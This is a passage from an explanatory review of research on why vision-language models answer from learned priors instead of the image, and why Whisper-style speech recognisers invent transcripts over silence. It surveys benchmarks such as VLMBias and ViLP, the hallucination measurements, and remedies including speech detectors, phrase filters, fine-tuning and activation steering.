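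The remaining questions are also a biased sample, because all three models answered them wrongly without the image, so on many of them the text probably points to a wrong option. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The filter selects what this report calls conflict items, where the prior favours a different answer from the one the image supports. These items are useful for finding prior override, but a low score on them doesn't mean that a model's original score came mostly from text. Asadi and colleagues recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

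### Does a high blind score mean that the model ignored the image?

A high blind score shows that the questions can be answered without the image, but not that the model ignored the images when it had them. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right without images and 80 with them. It may have answered 60 from the text and used the picture only for the other 20. Or it may have used all 100 pictures, which agreed with the text on most of the first 60. The mirage score is 75% (60/80) in both cases.

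Asadi and colleagues accept this and say they do not claim that models never use images. In their own data, GPT-5.1 scored 28 points higher on MMMU-Pro with images than without, which shows that models do use them.

The inference is a problem for studies that use it to label individual answers. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) labelled an answer given with an image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict this label from the internal activations of two open models. To keep the probes from predicting the label from the wording, they trained them on pairs of paraphrased questions about the same image, where one answer was mirage-like and the other was not. They tested the probes on up to 100 other answers, half of them mirage-like. The basic probes reached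 57% to 75% accuracy when they read the model's main stream of activations. The best probes, which used the difference between activations with and without the image, reached 71% to 97%.

However, the label also covers answers that the model checked against the image and confirmed. The best probes' success is also less surprising than it looks, because the label already depends on how much the image changed the answer.

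Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that a model produces mirages either by answering from the text alone or by building a false internal picture and answering from that. Their main evidence for the second source is VQA-RAD, where 98% of the mirage-like answers were to questions that seemed to need the image, while the wording of the questions did not make the right answer more probable. Removing textual clues from benchmarks would help only with the first source. They present this two-source explanation as a hypothesis because their findings are correlational and they did not test the effect of changing the activations.

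### Blurring the image instead of removing it

A model that uses an image should change its answers as the image gets worse. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) blurred the images in twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until the outlines of objects disappeared. They measured how often three small open models kept their original answer at every step. Averaged over the benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 28.7% of the time, its 3B version 32.2% and LLaVA-v1.6-7B 48.1%.

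On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, about half the answers never changed, and 93.3% of these were correct. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. The researchers take the unchanged answers as evidence that benchmarks reward models that are insensitive to visual detail.

But a model that made full use of every clear image could produce almost the same figures. It might answer about 93% of the questions correctly when the images are clear, and answer "no" to every question when they are too blurred to use. Its original "no" answers, about half of the total, would then stay the same through all the blurring. About 93% of them would be correct, because the model based them on the clear images, but accuracy on the whole set would fall to about 50%. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the clear image.

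In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked what the cows in a picture were eating. It answered "hay" at every level of blur, although the correct answer was "grains". Its explanation began with claims about the picture and ended with the general fact that cows eat hay.

Zhou and colleagues also removed the images altogether. On 42,078 questions, the three models scored 34% to 38%, compared with 55% to 68% with clear images. Only 44% to 47% of their answers stayed the same without the images.

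Blurring only the part that the question asks about is a more precise test. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, used an object detector to find that part and measured how much blurring it changed the model's probabilities for the next token:

VSI = KL(p(next token | image, question) ‖ p(next token | blurred image, question))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. VSI stands for Visual Sensitivity Index. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of questions had a VSI below 0.05, which means the blur hardly mattered. When Zhang blurred the whole image for one of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B, only 6% of questions had a VSI that low. The models evidently use the image, but often not the part the question is about.

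The insensitive questions partly overlapped across models, which suggests that something about the questions is responsible. Zhang argues that the fault lies between the image encoder and the decoder. On 83 of these questions, a classifier could use the encoder's output to tell blurred images from clear ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, while the model's most probable token changed on only 2% to 11% of the questions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the classifier would get 50% by guessing, and a blurred image can still be clear enough to answer the question, for example by showing a recognizable bus.

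Insensitivity does not always go with errors, either. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of questions wrong and none of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, a test of basic visual details, it got 15% of the least sensitive fifth wrong and 25% of the most sensitive fifth.

### Removing or replacing the object in question

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) found that all seven models they studied fell to between 50% and 57% accuracy on POPE with no image, which is close to chance. But randomly deleting 75% of the image tokens before they reached the decoder lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3%. The models need the image to do well on POPE, but apparently not much of it. One reason is that the encoder mixes information between patches, so the remaining tokens can carry traces of the deleted ones. However, the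 models still scored 76% to 81% when the researchers painted 75% of the picture black before encoding it.

When only the object that the question asked about was blacked out, the models on POPE still said it was there 67% to 94% of the time, compared with 93% to 99% for the original pictures. The black shape keeps the object's outline, which is good evidence that the object is there. Covering the area with a black rectangle instead lowered the range to 44%–84%. Even then, "yes" can be a reasonable guess, because a rectangle in a baseball player's hand may well hide a glove.

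The researchers also gave the models "unknown" as a third option. With no image, six of the seven models never chose it, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. But when heavy noise covered the image, Gemma-3-12B chose "unknown" for 78% of the questions and Qwen3-VL-32B for 81%.

In the most informative test, Lan and colleagues used an image generator to replace the object the question asked about with an unrelated one, which changed the correct answer to "no". Six models still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time. If the generator replaced the object cleanly, these answers are prior override, because the rest of the scene led the models to expect an object that the picture no longer showed.

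## What do models answer when the picture contradicts expectation?

When a picture contradicts a model's prior, the model's answer shows whether it relied on the prior or the picture. Vo and colleagues built VLMBias, a set of 1,392 test images, most of which show altered versions of familiar things.

The researchers made the animals and logos with image generators. For the animals, Gemini 2.0 Flash drew a side view of each one and added a leg. After discarding the failures, they had 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. For the logos, GPT-4o drew versions with an extra stripe, ring or star point, which appeared on cars or athletes' shoes. They generated the flags, boards, illusions and grids with code, which let them change exactly one element. The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

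The five models with perfect scores on the unaltered subjects were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The table gives their average results on the test images.

| Subject | Alteration | Correct | Prior answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Logos | Extra stripes, rings or similar | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% | 88.9% |
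| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | Half changed so that the usual answer is wrong | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The 17.05% quoted earlier is the average over the seven subjects. It slightly overstates how well the models did, because half of the illusions are unaltered. If only the altered illusions were included, on which the models scored 23.7%, the seven-subject average would be 13.2%. About 91% of the wrong answers were the prior answer.

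In the patterned grids, the expectation comes from the picture itself. The researchers invented the patterns, so the models could not have learned them in training. Even so, more than half of the wrong counts matched the number that would fit the pattern in the surrounding cells.

In a test with 78 participants, people counted the legs correctly on 93.75% of the altered animals when they saw each picture for two seconds. When they saw it for only a fifth of a second, they got 50% right and gave the animal's usual number of legs much more often, so people also fall back on expectation when they have little time to look.

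### Can the models count the legs at all?

The perfect scores on unaltered images show that the models have learned how many legs a dog has, but not that they can count them, because a model can answer "four" or "32 chess pieces" from memory.

Counting is hard for current models even when they have no strong expectation. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) tested them on images grouped by the number of objects. Between the groups with the fewest and the most objects, exact accuracy fell from 75% to 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 60% to 5% for Claude Sonnet 5. This may explain some of the errors on chess pieces and large boards, but it is a weaker explanation for the errors on animals, which have only three or five legs.

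Vo and colleagues tested this more directly with a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision. On pictures of four or five plain rectangles, it got 65.5% right, where guessing would give 50%. On a matching set of four- and five-legged mammals, it got 49.7% right and answered "four" for nearly all of the five-legged ones. The model therefore counted poorly even with plain rectangles, and the familiar animals made its counting worse.

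Moondream-2B, an open model with only 2 billion parameters, counted the legs correctly for 74.4% of the altered animals in VLMBias, far more than any of the five leading models. It counts by listing the coordinates of each object it finds. Having to locate each leg seems to make it less likely to give the usual number from memory.

### Removing the background and changing the prompt

If a model recalls the number of legs because it recognises a puma, hiding most of the puma should make its answers more accurate. Vo and colleagues cropped the animals to their legs, cut the logos out of their surroundings and redrew the other subjects without their familiar settings. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of answers that matched the prior fell from 75.7% to 35.1%.

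Only about half of the answers that no longer matched the prior became correct. The share of other wrong answers rose from about 7% to 27%, which suggests that reliance on the prior had masked poor counting. Cropping also makes the legs a larger part of the picture, so this test both weakens the prior and strengthens the evidence.

Naming the subject lowered accuracy. When the researchers wrote a name such as "Adidas" at the top of the image, accuracy fell by 4.5 percentage points. Putting the name in the question lowered it by 4.8 points for the two models they tested. For o4-mini, accuracy on chess pieces fell from 44.1% to 15.6%.

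Warning the models hardly helped. Asking them to double-check their answers raised accuracy by 2.7 points, and telling them to answer only from the image and not from prior knowledge raised it by 1.9 points. Even when shown the ordinary and the altered animal side by side, the models noticed the difference in the number of legs only 11.8% of the time.

The researchers conclude that models fail because memorised knowledge overrides what the encoder has picked up, but poor perception probably contributes too. Accuracy was 0.4% on car logos and 17.6% on the larger shoe logos. The researchers point out that accuracy barely changed with image size, from 15.4% at 384 pixels to 18.3% at 1,152. However, a larger image does not guarantee that more detail reaches the decoder, and a car logo takes up a small part of the picture at any size.

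### Reasoning length and newer models

o3, o4-mini and Grok-4 write out reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy rose with the number of reasoning tokens to a maximum of about 40% and then fell, while the share of prior answers went on falling. On 36% of the questions, o3 used no reasoning tokens at all. These are correlations, since each model chose how long to reason and may have reasoned longest about the questions it found hardest.

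The newest models in the study did not do much better overall. Grok-4 scored 17.7% and GPT-5 30.7%. GPT-5 got 84.7% of the chess questions right but only 4.8% of the animal questions.

The 2026 models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored much higher, but on only 128 questions, which may be easier or harder than the full set.

Among older open models, larger ones did not reliably do better. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave the answer expected from prior knowledge 67.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for the 7-billion version, and was slightly less accurate. Larger models may have learned more about dogs and flags without getting better at counting. Zhou and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 197 pairs of ordinary and altered VLMBias images. The model answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary images and six of the altered ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs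 where it got the ordinary image right, it gave the same answer for the altered image.

### Three pictures for each question

VLMBias mostly tests counting. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range with a benchmark called ViLP. It has 300 questions, each with three pictures and three one-word answers. One picture fits the prior answer and the other two contradict it. For example, the prior answer to a question about the shape of a soccer ball is "sphere", but one picture shows a ring-shaped ball, for which the correct answer is "torus".

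According to the researchers, the question alone in a good conflict item should make the prior answer very probable and the input answer very improbable, and adding the picture should reverse this. They designed the items around human expectations, then checked them by giving GPT-4o the questions without the pictures. It gave the prior answer to 92.33% of the questions and almost never gave either of the other two answers.

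With the pictures, GPT-4o got 66.17% of ViLP's conflict items right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest among the models, at 70.00%, and people scored 98.33%. The models did much better than on VLMBias, perhaps because many of the ViLP pictures change a whole object or scene, while VLMBias changes one small part.

In this version of the test, each question follows a "distractor fact", a statement that points to the prior answer. Luo and colleagues expected the fact to mislead the models, and it often did mislead weaker ones. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 35.3% with the fact and 41.5% without it. But GPT-4o did better with the fact, scoring 66.17% compared with 56.00% without it. They suggest that the fact makes it clearer what the question is about.

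A model can score low on ViLP because it answers in the wrong format rather than because it relies on its prior. Cambrian-8B scored 8.67%, but in 62% of cases it didn't give a one-word answer as instructed. After reading these answers by hand, the researchers put its accuracy at about 48%.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, also stated the prior in the prompt before asking about the picture. Their altered images ranged from missing body parts to brain scans whose tumour area came from a different type of scan. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original images to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. Adding crops or enlarged views of the relevant area helped these two models, but it made little difference to several open models or made them worse.

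### Showing the model examples first

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, Princeton, 2026) tries to separate perception failure from use failure by giving the model worked examples in the prompt. For example, before the question about a three-legged peacock, the model sees other animals with the correct numbers of legs. The examples don't change the model's weights, so they are unlikely to teach it to see something it couldn't see before.

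The researchers compared ordinary images with conflict items across five tasks. Both kinds of image should benefit about equally if the examples only taught the answer format, but the conflict items should benefit more if the examples helped the model overcome its prior. The researchers balanced the answers in the examples so that a model couldn't gain by copying the most common one. Where possible, they also used equal numbers of ordinary and altered images.

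With 16 examples, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B rose by 27.2 percentage points on conflict items and by 2.9 points on ordinary images. The 32B version's accuracy rose by 15.1 points on conflict items and fell by 1.6 points on ordinary images. The table breaks these changes down by task.

| Task | 8B, conflict | 32B, conflict | 235B, conflict | 235B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting animal legs | +8.6 | +32.6 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
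| Colour of animals | +6.7 | +15.3 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape of traffic signs | +4.8 | +12.3 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction an object faces | −11.5 | +21.0 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
| Position of two objects | −3.4 | +5.2 | +12.3 | +2.9 |

This is strong evidence that the larger models already had much of the ability they needed. The smaller models gained less, and their gains were less specific to conflict items. Shuffling the labels in the examples hardly affected the smaller models, which suggests they made little use of what the examples showed.

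The result also holds outside the Qwen3-VL family. Five models of roughly 30 billion parameters, from different families, gained between 9.7 and 30.3 points on ordinary and conflict items combined. Qwen3.5 27B rose from 44.1% to 74.5%, and Gemma-4 31B from 75.2% to 86.6%.

The examples may work largely by changing the prior. About half of them show something unusual, so the model can infer that unusual pictures are common in this test. In the earlier calculation, the prior was 99 to 1 for four legs and the image evidence was 20 to 1 for five. If the examples bring the prior down to even odds, the probability of "five" rises from 17% to 95% with the same image evidence.

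A weaker prior makes errors on ordinary pictures more likely. Suppose a picture shows a normal dog, but a shadow makes the image evidence favour five legs by 3 to 1. With the original prior, the model would still give "four" a probability of 97%. With even prior odds, it would give "five" a probability of 75%. This could explain why accuracy on ordinary animals fell by 6 to 7 points in the two larger models. A user whose photographs are nearly all ordinary might be better off without the examples.

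The examples did not fix poor counting. They helped less with altered animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer. Wang and colleagues also used 450 pictures of 8 to 16 simple shapes each, where no prior favours a particular number. On these, the examples raised accuracy for some numbers of shapes and lowered it for others, including 10 and 15.

In another test, the researchers gave no examples but blocked the model from using image tokens that represented the animal's identity. Gemma-4's accuracy at counting legs rose from 40.9% to 58.8%, and blocking the same number of random tokens did not help as much. Like Vo and colleagues' background test, this suggests that recognising the animal triggers the usual answer.

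Vo and colleagues had also tried giving models examples, with one ordinary and one altered animal. The results were mixed, although they write that this does not help. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 25.3%, while o4-mini's rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%, and some of o4-mini's responses expressed doubt about the labels. With firmer labels and a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs, o4-mini gave the usual number only 13% of the time, but it was correct only 8% of the time. Nearly four in five of its answers were other wrong numbers, so weakening its prior was not enough to make it count correctly.

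### When the model should have ignored the picture

A model can also follow the picture when the user wants general knowledge, as in the earlier case of the watermelon with a red rind. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, measured how often this happens in five open models. They used 469 pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked both about the picture ("What color is this strawberry here?") and about general knowledge ("What color is a strawberry usually?").

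All five models were 86% to 96% accurate on questions about the picture, whether the objects were ordinary or recoloured. The table shows the results for questions about the objects' usual colour.

| Model | Beside an ordinary picture | Beside a recoloured picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 95.1% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.7% | 55.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 94.7% | 21.7% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 91.7% | 32.4% |
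| PaliGemma 10B | 93.0% | 44.6% |

High scores on pictures that show the usual colour don't prove that the models recalled it, because they could have read it off the picture. But in many cases the models evidently knew the usual colour and failed to use that knowledge. Lietzow and colleagues found that disabling a small set of network components made models give the picture's colour even where they had correctly given the usual one.

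The larger model did better in both families tested at two sizes. Qwen2.5-VL 7B also did much better than LLaVA-NeXT 7B, so size isn't the only factor. All five models have 10 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to leading models.

### How the question and the task decide the answer

The same model can wrongly give the expected answer on one task and wrongly report what the picture shows on another. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got only 0.2% of Vo and colleagues' altered animals right, nearly always failing to report the extra leg. But it usually reported a recoloured object's colour in the picture correctly, and often gave that colour even when asked for the object's usual colour.

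A likely reason is the strength of the visual evidence. A blue strawberry is blue all over, so many image tokens carry the colour. An extra leg covers a small area, may look much like the other legs, and changes the answer only if the model counts all of them. When the evidence is strong and the question is about general knowledge, the main risk is that the model follows the picture when it shouldn't, whereas with weak evidence and a question about the picture, the risk is that it answers from its prior.

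Small changes in wording matter when they change how the model works out its answer. Vo and colleagues asked half of their questions as "How many legs does this animal have?" and half as "Count the legs of this animal." The second wording raised accuracy by only 1.2 points for the five leading models, but it raised accuracy from 29.5% to 45.3% for two versions of Molmo, an open model trained to point at objects. The word "count" led Molmo to point more often, in 63% of cases instead of 39%. Zhou and colleagues' small Qwen model does not have this pointing behavior, and it failed on the altered animals with either wording.

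The task can affect a model's answer as much as the wording does. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a missing word, as in "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, but the sentence alone suggests "volleyball". When a model gave the same wrong word with the picture as without it, the researchers asked it directly about the picture, with questions like "Is soccer being played in the image?" Four small open models correctly answered yes in 64% to 93% of these cases.

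The right answer to all of these questions was yes, so the models' correct answers don't prove that they recognized the soccer game and ignored it when filling in the blank. When the right answer was no, as with "Are the women playing volleyball?", the models were correct in only 16% to 30% of the same cases. Some of the apparent recognition may therefore come from the tendency to answer yes that also distorted the POPE scores.

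## Why do speech recognisers write sentences nobody said?

Besides writing text over silence, speech recognisers sometimes add an invented sentence after real speech. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) had Whisper transcribe "pick the bread and peanut butter" twice. Both transcripts began "Take the bread and add butter." One continued with text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the other with an instruction to dip two or three sticks in egg wash.

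The recogniser mistranscribed the opening sentence the same way in both runs, then added invented text that differed between runs.

### Telling invention from mishearing

Making a speech recogniser better at distinguishing sounds doesn't seem to stop it from inventing text. Radford and colleagues found that larger Whisper models steadily improved at telling similar-sounding words apart, but repeated phrases and transcripts unrelated to the audio were harder to reduce.

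The standard measure of accuracy, the word error rate, hides the difference:

WER = (substituted words + inserted words + missing words) / words actually spoken

Word error rate counts an invented word the same as a misheard one. As Koenecke and colleagues point out, a reader can guess that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", but has no such clue that a plausible sentence was never spoken. The formula divides by the number of words spoken, so it is undefined for a silent recording. Researchers therefore report a hallucination rate for silent recordings, the share for which the recogniser produces any text.

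Automated judges have the same difficulty as human readers. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) used a language model to separate Whisper's hallucinations from its other errors. The model's F1 score was 58.7% with the correct transcript and 32.8% without it. Running the recogniser twice, as Koenecke and colleagues did, exposes hallucinations that change between runs but misses those that stay the same, many of which come from silence.

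### From silence to "thank you for watching"

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of online audio with transcripts. According to its model card, the large-v3 version has the same design as the earlier large models apart from minor changes. It was still being downloaded about 4.6 million times a month when Zolkepli checked in 2026.

Suppose the recording is 30 seconds of room tone. The encoder turns it into vectors as usual. The decoder begins with a start-of-transcript marker, and its early predictions include a probability for "no speech". The software records this probability but doesn't stop the decoder. After choosing tokens for the language and the task, the decoder must either end the transcript or begin a sentence.

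If the decoder begins a sentence, the prior determines which one. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the training data paired some silence, noise and music with unrelated text, a general problem covered in a later section. Closing music with a caption thanking viewers would be one such pair. Once the decoder has written "Thank", the text so far makes "you" very likely, and each further word makes the rest of the stock phrase even more likely.

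By default, the software then discards the text only if the no-speech score is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the tokens is below −1. Radford and colleagues added the second condition because the no-speech score alone was unreliable, but a stock phrase easily scores above −1. Suppose the decoder gives "thank", "you", "for", "watching" and the end of the transcript probabilities of 0.3, 0.9, 0.6, 0.95 and 0.9. The whole sentence has a probability of only 14%, but its average log-probability is −0.4, so the software keeps it even if the no-speech score is 0.99.

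Each condition fails in practice. Aparin and colleagues applied both to UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 short clips of city noise, and text remained for 67% of clips with Whisper small and 96% with large-v3. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* reports corresponding figures of 12% and 76% for a simpler rule that discards text whenever the no-speech score exceeds 0.6. The small model apparently gives most city noise a high no-speech score, but its confidence in the sentence then overrides that score. Large-v3 usually gives the noise a low no-speech score.

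Published rates therefore depend heavily on what the researchers count. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) counted any output at all from large-v3 on the same clips and got a rate of 99.97%. The output was "so" for 55.2% of the clips, and only 8.5% of the outputs were longer than five tokens. Barański and colleagues found text for 40.3% of a much larger set of about 300,000 recordings without speech.

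### Why the words repeat

Loops also arise because the decoder conditions on its own text. If it has already written a phrase twice, a third repetition is likely, and each repetition makes the next more likely. A decoder that always picks the most probable token may keep repeating the phrase. The prior here comes from the preceding text more than from any particular sentence in the training data.

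Whisper's software detects loops by compressing the output, because repetitive text shrinks a lot. If the text shrinks by more than a factor of 2.4, the software transcribes that window of audio again with more randomness in the choice of tokens. The software also gives the model each window's text as context for the next. In Radford and colleagues' tests on seven sets of long recordings, adding this context lowered the average word error rate from 10.2% to 10.0%, but raised the rate from 4.6% to 6.2% on one set of talk show clips.

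Zolkepli tested repetition with 1,440 clips in which a word or phrase recurs a known number of times. In 95% of clips, large-v3 wrote no more repetitions than the recording contained. Turbo, a faster version with four decoder layers instead of 32, wrote at least 18 times the true number in its worst 5% of clips. Turbo looped on only 17.2% of the clips where large-v3 looped, so the two models mostly fail on different recordings.

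### Recognisers that work frame by frame

Some recognisers, such as those using connectionist temporal classification (CTC), have no decoder that continues a text. A CTC model divides the sound into short frames and labels each one with a letter, a piece of a word or a "blank". The software then merges adjacent repeats and deletes the blanks. Silence should produce a blank for every frame, which gives an empty transcript without the model having to predict where the text ends.

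Conformer-CTC-Large, a widely used model of this type, produced text for 13.5% of the city-noise clips in Wang and colleagues' test, while Whisper produced text for 99.97%. The models also had different training data, so the design may not account for the whole gap. However, Radford and colleagues found Whisper more accurate than this CTC model on all seven sets of long recordings, and they suspect that Whisper's decoder is partly responsible for its robustness.

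Transducers also label the sound with words and blanks as they move through it, but they add a small network that takes the text produced so far as input. This network gives them their own language prior, and a later section covers methods that subtract it.

Both types can produce transcripts that don't match the audio. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) skipped single encoder blocks in one CTC model and one transducer. Skipping the last block made nearly every transcript diverge, while skipping middle blocks had little effect. Recognisers don't skip blocks in ordinary use, and Sayed and colleagues present the result as a precondition for hallucination, not a full explanation.

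### Invented text in recordings of people with aphasia

Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 short interview clips through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and in 1.2% of clips from the control group. These rates are probably too low, because the method missed inventions that were the same in both runs.

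The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful. These included descriptions of violence, made-up names or illnesses, and phrases that imitate a broadcaster or a website. When one speaker described a boy with an umbrella, Whisper added a rambling passage in which the boy "killed a number of people".

Pauses seem to be part of the cause. On average, 41% of an aphasia clip contained no voice, compared with 15% of a control clip. But within the aphasia group, the share without voice was only slightly higher in clips with inventions (42.4%) than in the rest (40.6%). Clips with more words were also more likely to contain an invention.

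When the researchers repeated the test in December 2023, Whisper invented text for only 12 of the 187 clips where it had done so before. It had invented text in 83% of the earlier runs on these clips, so chance can't explain the drop.

Five other companies' services invented no comparable text on the 187 clips. But the researchers had chosen these clips because Whisper failed on them, so the result is weak evidence of how often the other services invent text elsewhere. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared six services using transcripts from October 2023. All six had word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia.

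More than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers who worked with Whisper also told the Associated Press that its transcripts contained invented passages (Fortune, 2024).

### Speech detectors and phrase filters

A common remedy is to run a speech detector first and give Whisper only the parts it identifies as speech. Detectors also make mistakes, and Wang and colleagues cite one that correctly classified only 61% of the clips in a set of environmental sounds. But in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, WhisperX, a version of Whisper with a detector in front, cut large-v3's average hallucination rate on three sets of sounds from 47.2% to 5.2%. It rejected none of the real speech in a test on audiobooks.

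Another remedy is to delete known hallucinated phrases from the transcript. Barański and colleagues proposed a list of such phrases, which they call a bag of hallucinations. In the same comparison, a phrase list lowered the rate on city noise only from 76.1% to 75.4%, but the researchers had compiled it from a small set of other sounds.

Zolkepli merged several public lists into 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. The phrases matched 53.6% of what large-v3 wrote over real recordings without speech, but also roughly a fifth of the transcripts of clips from the same source that did contain speech. People do say "thank you", so a filter that removes these phrases without checking the audio will delete some real speech.

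Both remedies leave the model unchanged. A detector doesn't help when it lets a pause through, and Koenecke and colleagues' examples show invented text attached to real speech. Zolkepli notes that vLLM, a common program for running models, doesn't offer Whisper's no-speech threshold or its check for repetitive text.

The problem can spread to other models. Developers train new recognisers on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out the hallucinations. Zolkepli argues that this filtering leaves almost no training examples where the correct output is empty, so the new model hallucinates too.

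### Quiet models that miss real speech

Training on noise with empty transcripts can reduce invented text, but it can also teach a model to write less in general. Zolkepli's benchmark therefore measures both how often a model writes words when nobody speaks and how often it recovers short spoken phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The last two models in the table are versions of Whisper that the company Mesolitica trained further for Malay, using data that included non-speech audio.

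| Model | Words over silence | Words over music | Words over other sounds | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 63.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 97.0% | 89.9% | 69.8% |
| Whisper turbo | 59.5% | 96.7% | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Malay large-v2 | 35.7% | 69.7% | 76.0% | 31.3% |
| Malay turbo | 16.7% | 31.0% | 9.3% | 41.1% |

Zolkepli concludes that reducing one failure makes the other more common. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The phrases are in 83 languages, and the Malay models had become much worse at most languages other than Malay, so they would have missed many of the phrases even if training hadn't made them more likely to output nothing. But Malay turbo also wrote nothing for 58% of the clips with repeated speech, which does suggest a general tendency to output nothing.

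Zolkepli then trained large-v3 further in 33 configurations, with two versions of each. Both learned from silence, noise and music with empty transcripts, along with some real speech. One version also had 22,845 clips of synthetic voices saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, so the model could learn to write "thank you for watching" only when somebody says it.

With the spoken phrases added to its training data, the model wrote words for fewer real recordings without speech in 31 of the 33 pairs (a median drop of 11.8 percentage points) and recovered more spoken phrases in 32 (a median gain of 18.6 points). It wrote words for speechless recordings less often even though the added clips cut the share of training examples with an empty transcript from 77% to 47%. This is good evidence that it learned to distinguish speech from non-speech.

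It is less clear whether the particular phrases mattered, because the added clips also supplied a lot of speech in many languages, which may have helped the model in general. Training a third version on other sentences in the same languages would have separated the two explanations. The test phrases were synthetic too, so the gain may be smaller with human voices.

The model that Zolkepli rates best produced words for one of the 42 silent clips (2.4%), compared with 61.9% before training. On real recordings without speech, the rate fell from 99.9% to 47.8%. The model also recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, up from 69.8%. However, its word error rate on English audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, and it got worse on a test of 58 languages. This model comes from one of the two exceptional pairs. The other model in the pair, trained without the spoken phrases, produced words for only 15.0% of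 the real recordings without speech, but it recovered just 51.1% of the phrases.

### Changing the model from inside

Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of Whisper responsible for invented text by studying the decoder's attention heads, components that each determine which earlier tokens to draw on. Whisper large-v3 has 20 heads in every decoder layer. Disabling heads 1, 6 and 11 cut the hallucination rate on city noise from 99.97% to 24.1%, but raised the word error rate on audiobooks from 2.1% to 3.6%.

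Training only these heads on 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts worked better, with a hallucination rate of 15.5% and almost no loss of accuracy. When the researchers trained the whole decoder this way, it stopped inventing text but also got every word of real speech wrong.

Aparin and colleagues changed the output of Whisper's encoder without changing the model's weights. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a long list of features, most of them zero. They then used a classifier to find the features that best distinguished noises that made Whisper write text from noises that didn't. Shifting 25 of these features in the last encoder layer cut the hallucination rate of Whisper small from 72.63% to 14.11% across 26,963 clips.

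The loss of accuracy depended on the language. The word error rate on clear English audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.5%, while the character error rate on one Chinese test rose from 22% to 79%. A likely reason is that the autoencoder's training data contained no Chinese speech.

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* describes a similar change in the decoder. It compares the decoder's activations for noises that produced text with those for noises that didn't, and finds the few directions in which they differ most. It then removes part of each activation vector h:

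h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

The rows of B are the chosen directions, and α sets how much of h's component along them to remove. Removing it raises the no-speech score, so the software discards more of the text. Across three model sizes and three sets of sounds, the average hallucination rate fell from 31.31% to 2.44%. A gated version, which makes the change only if the no-speech score already suggests that there is no speech, reached 3.74% and did less damage to transcripts of real speech.

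The table compares results for large-v3. The starting rates differ because the researchers counted hallucinations differently.

| Method | Hallucination rate on city noise | Word error rate on clear audiobooks |
|---|---|---|
| Training three heads per layer | 99.97% → 15.5% | 2.1% → 2.2% |
| Shifting autoencoder features in two layers | 96.0% → 19.9% | 2.1% → 3.7% |
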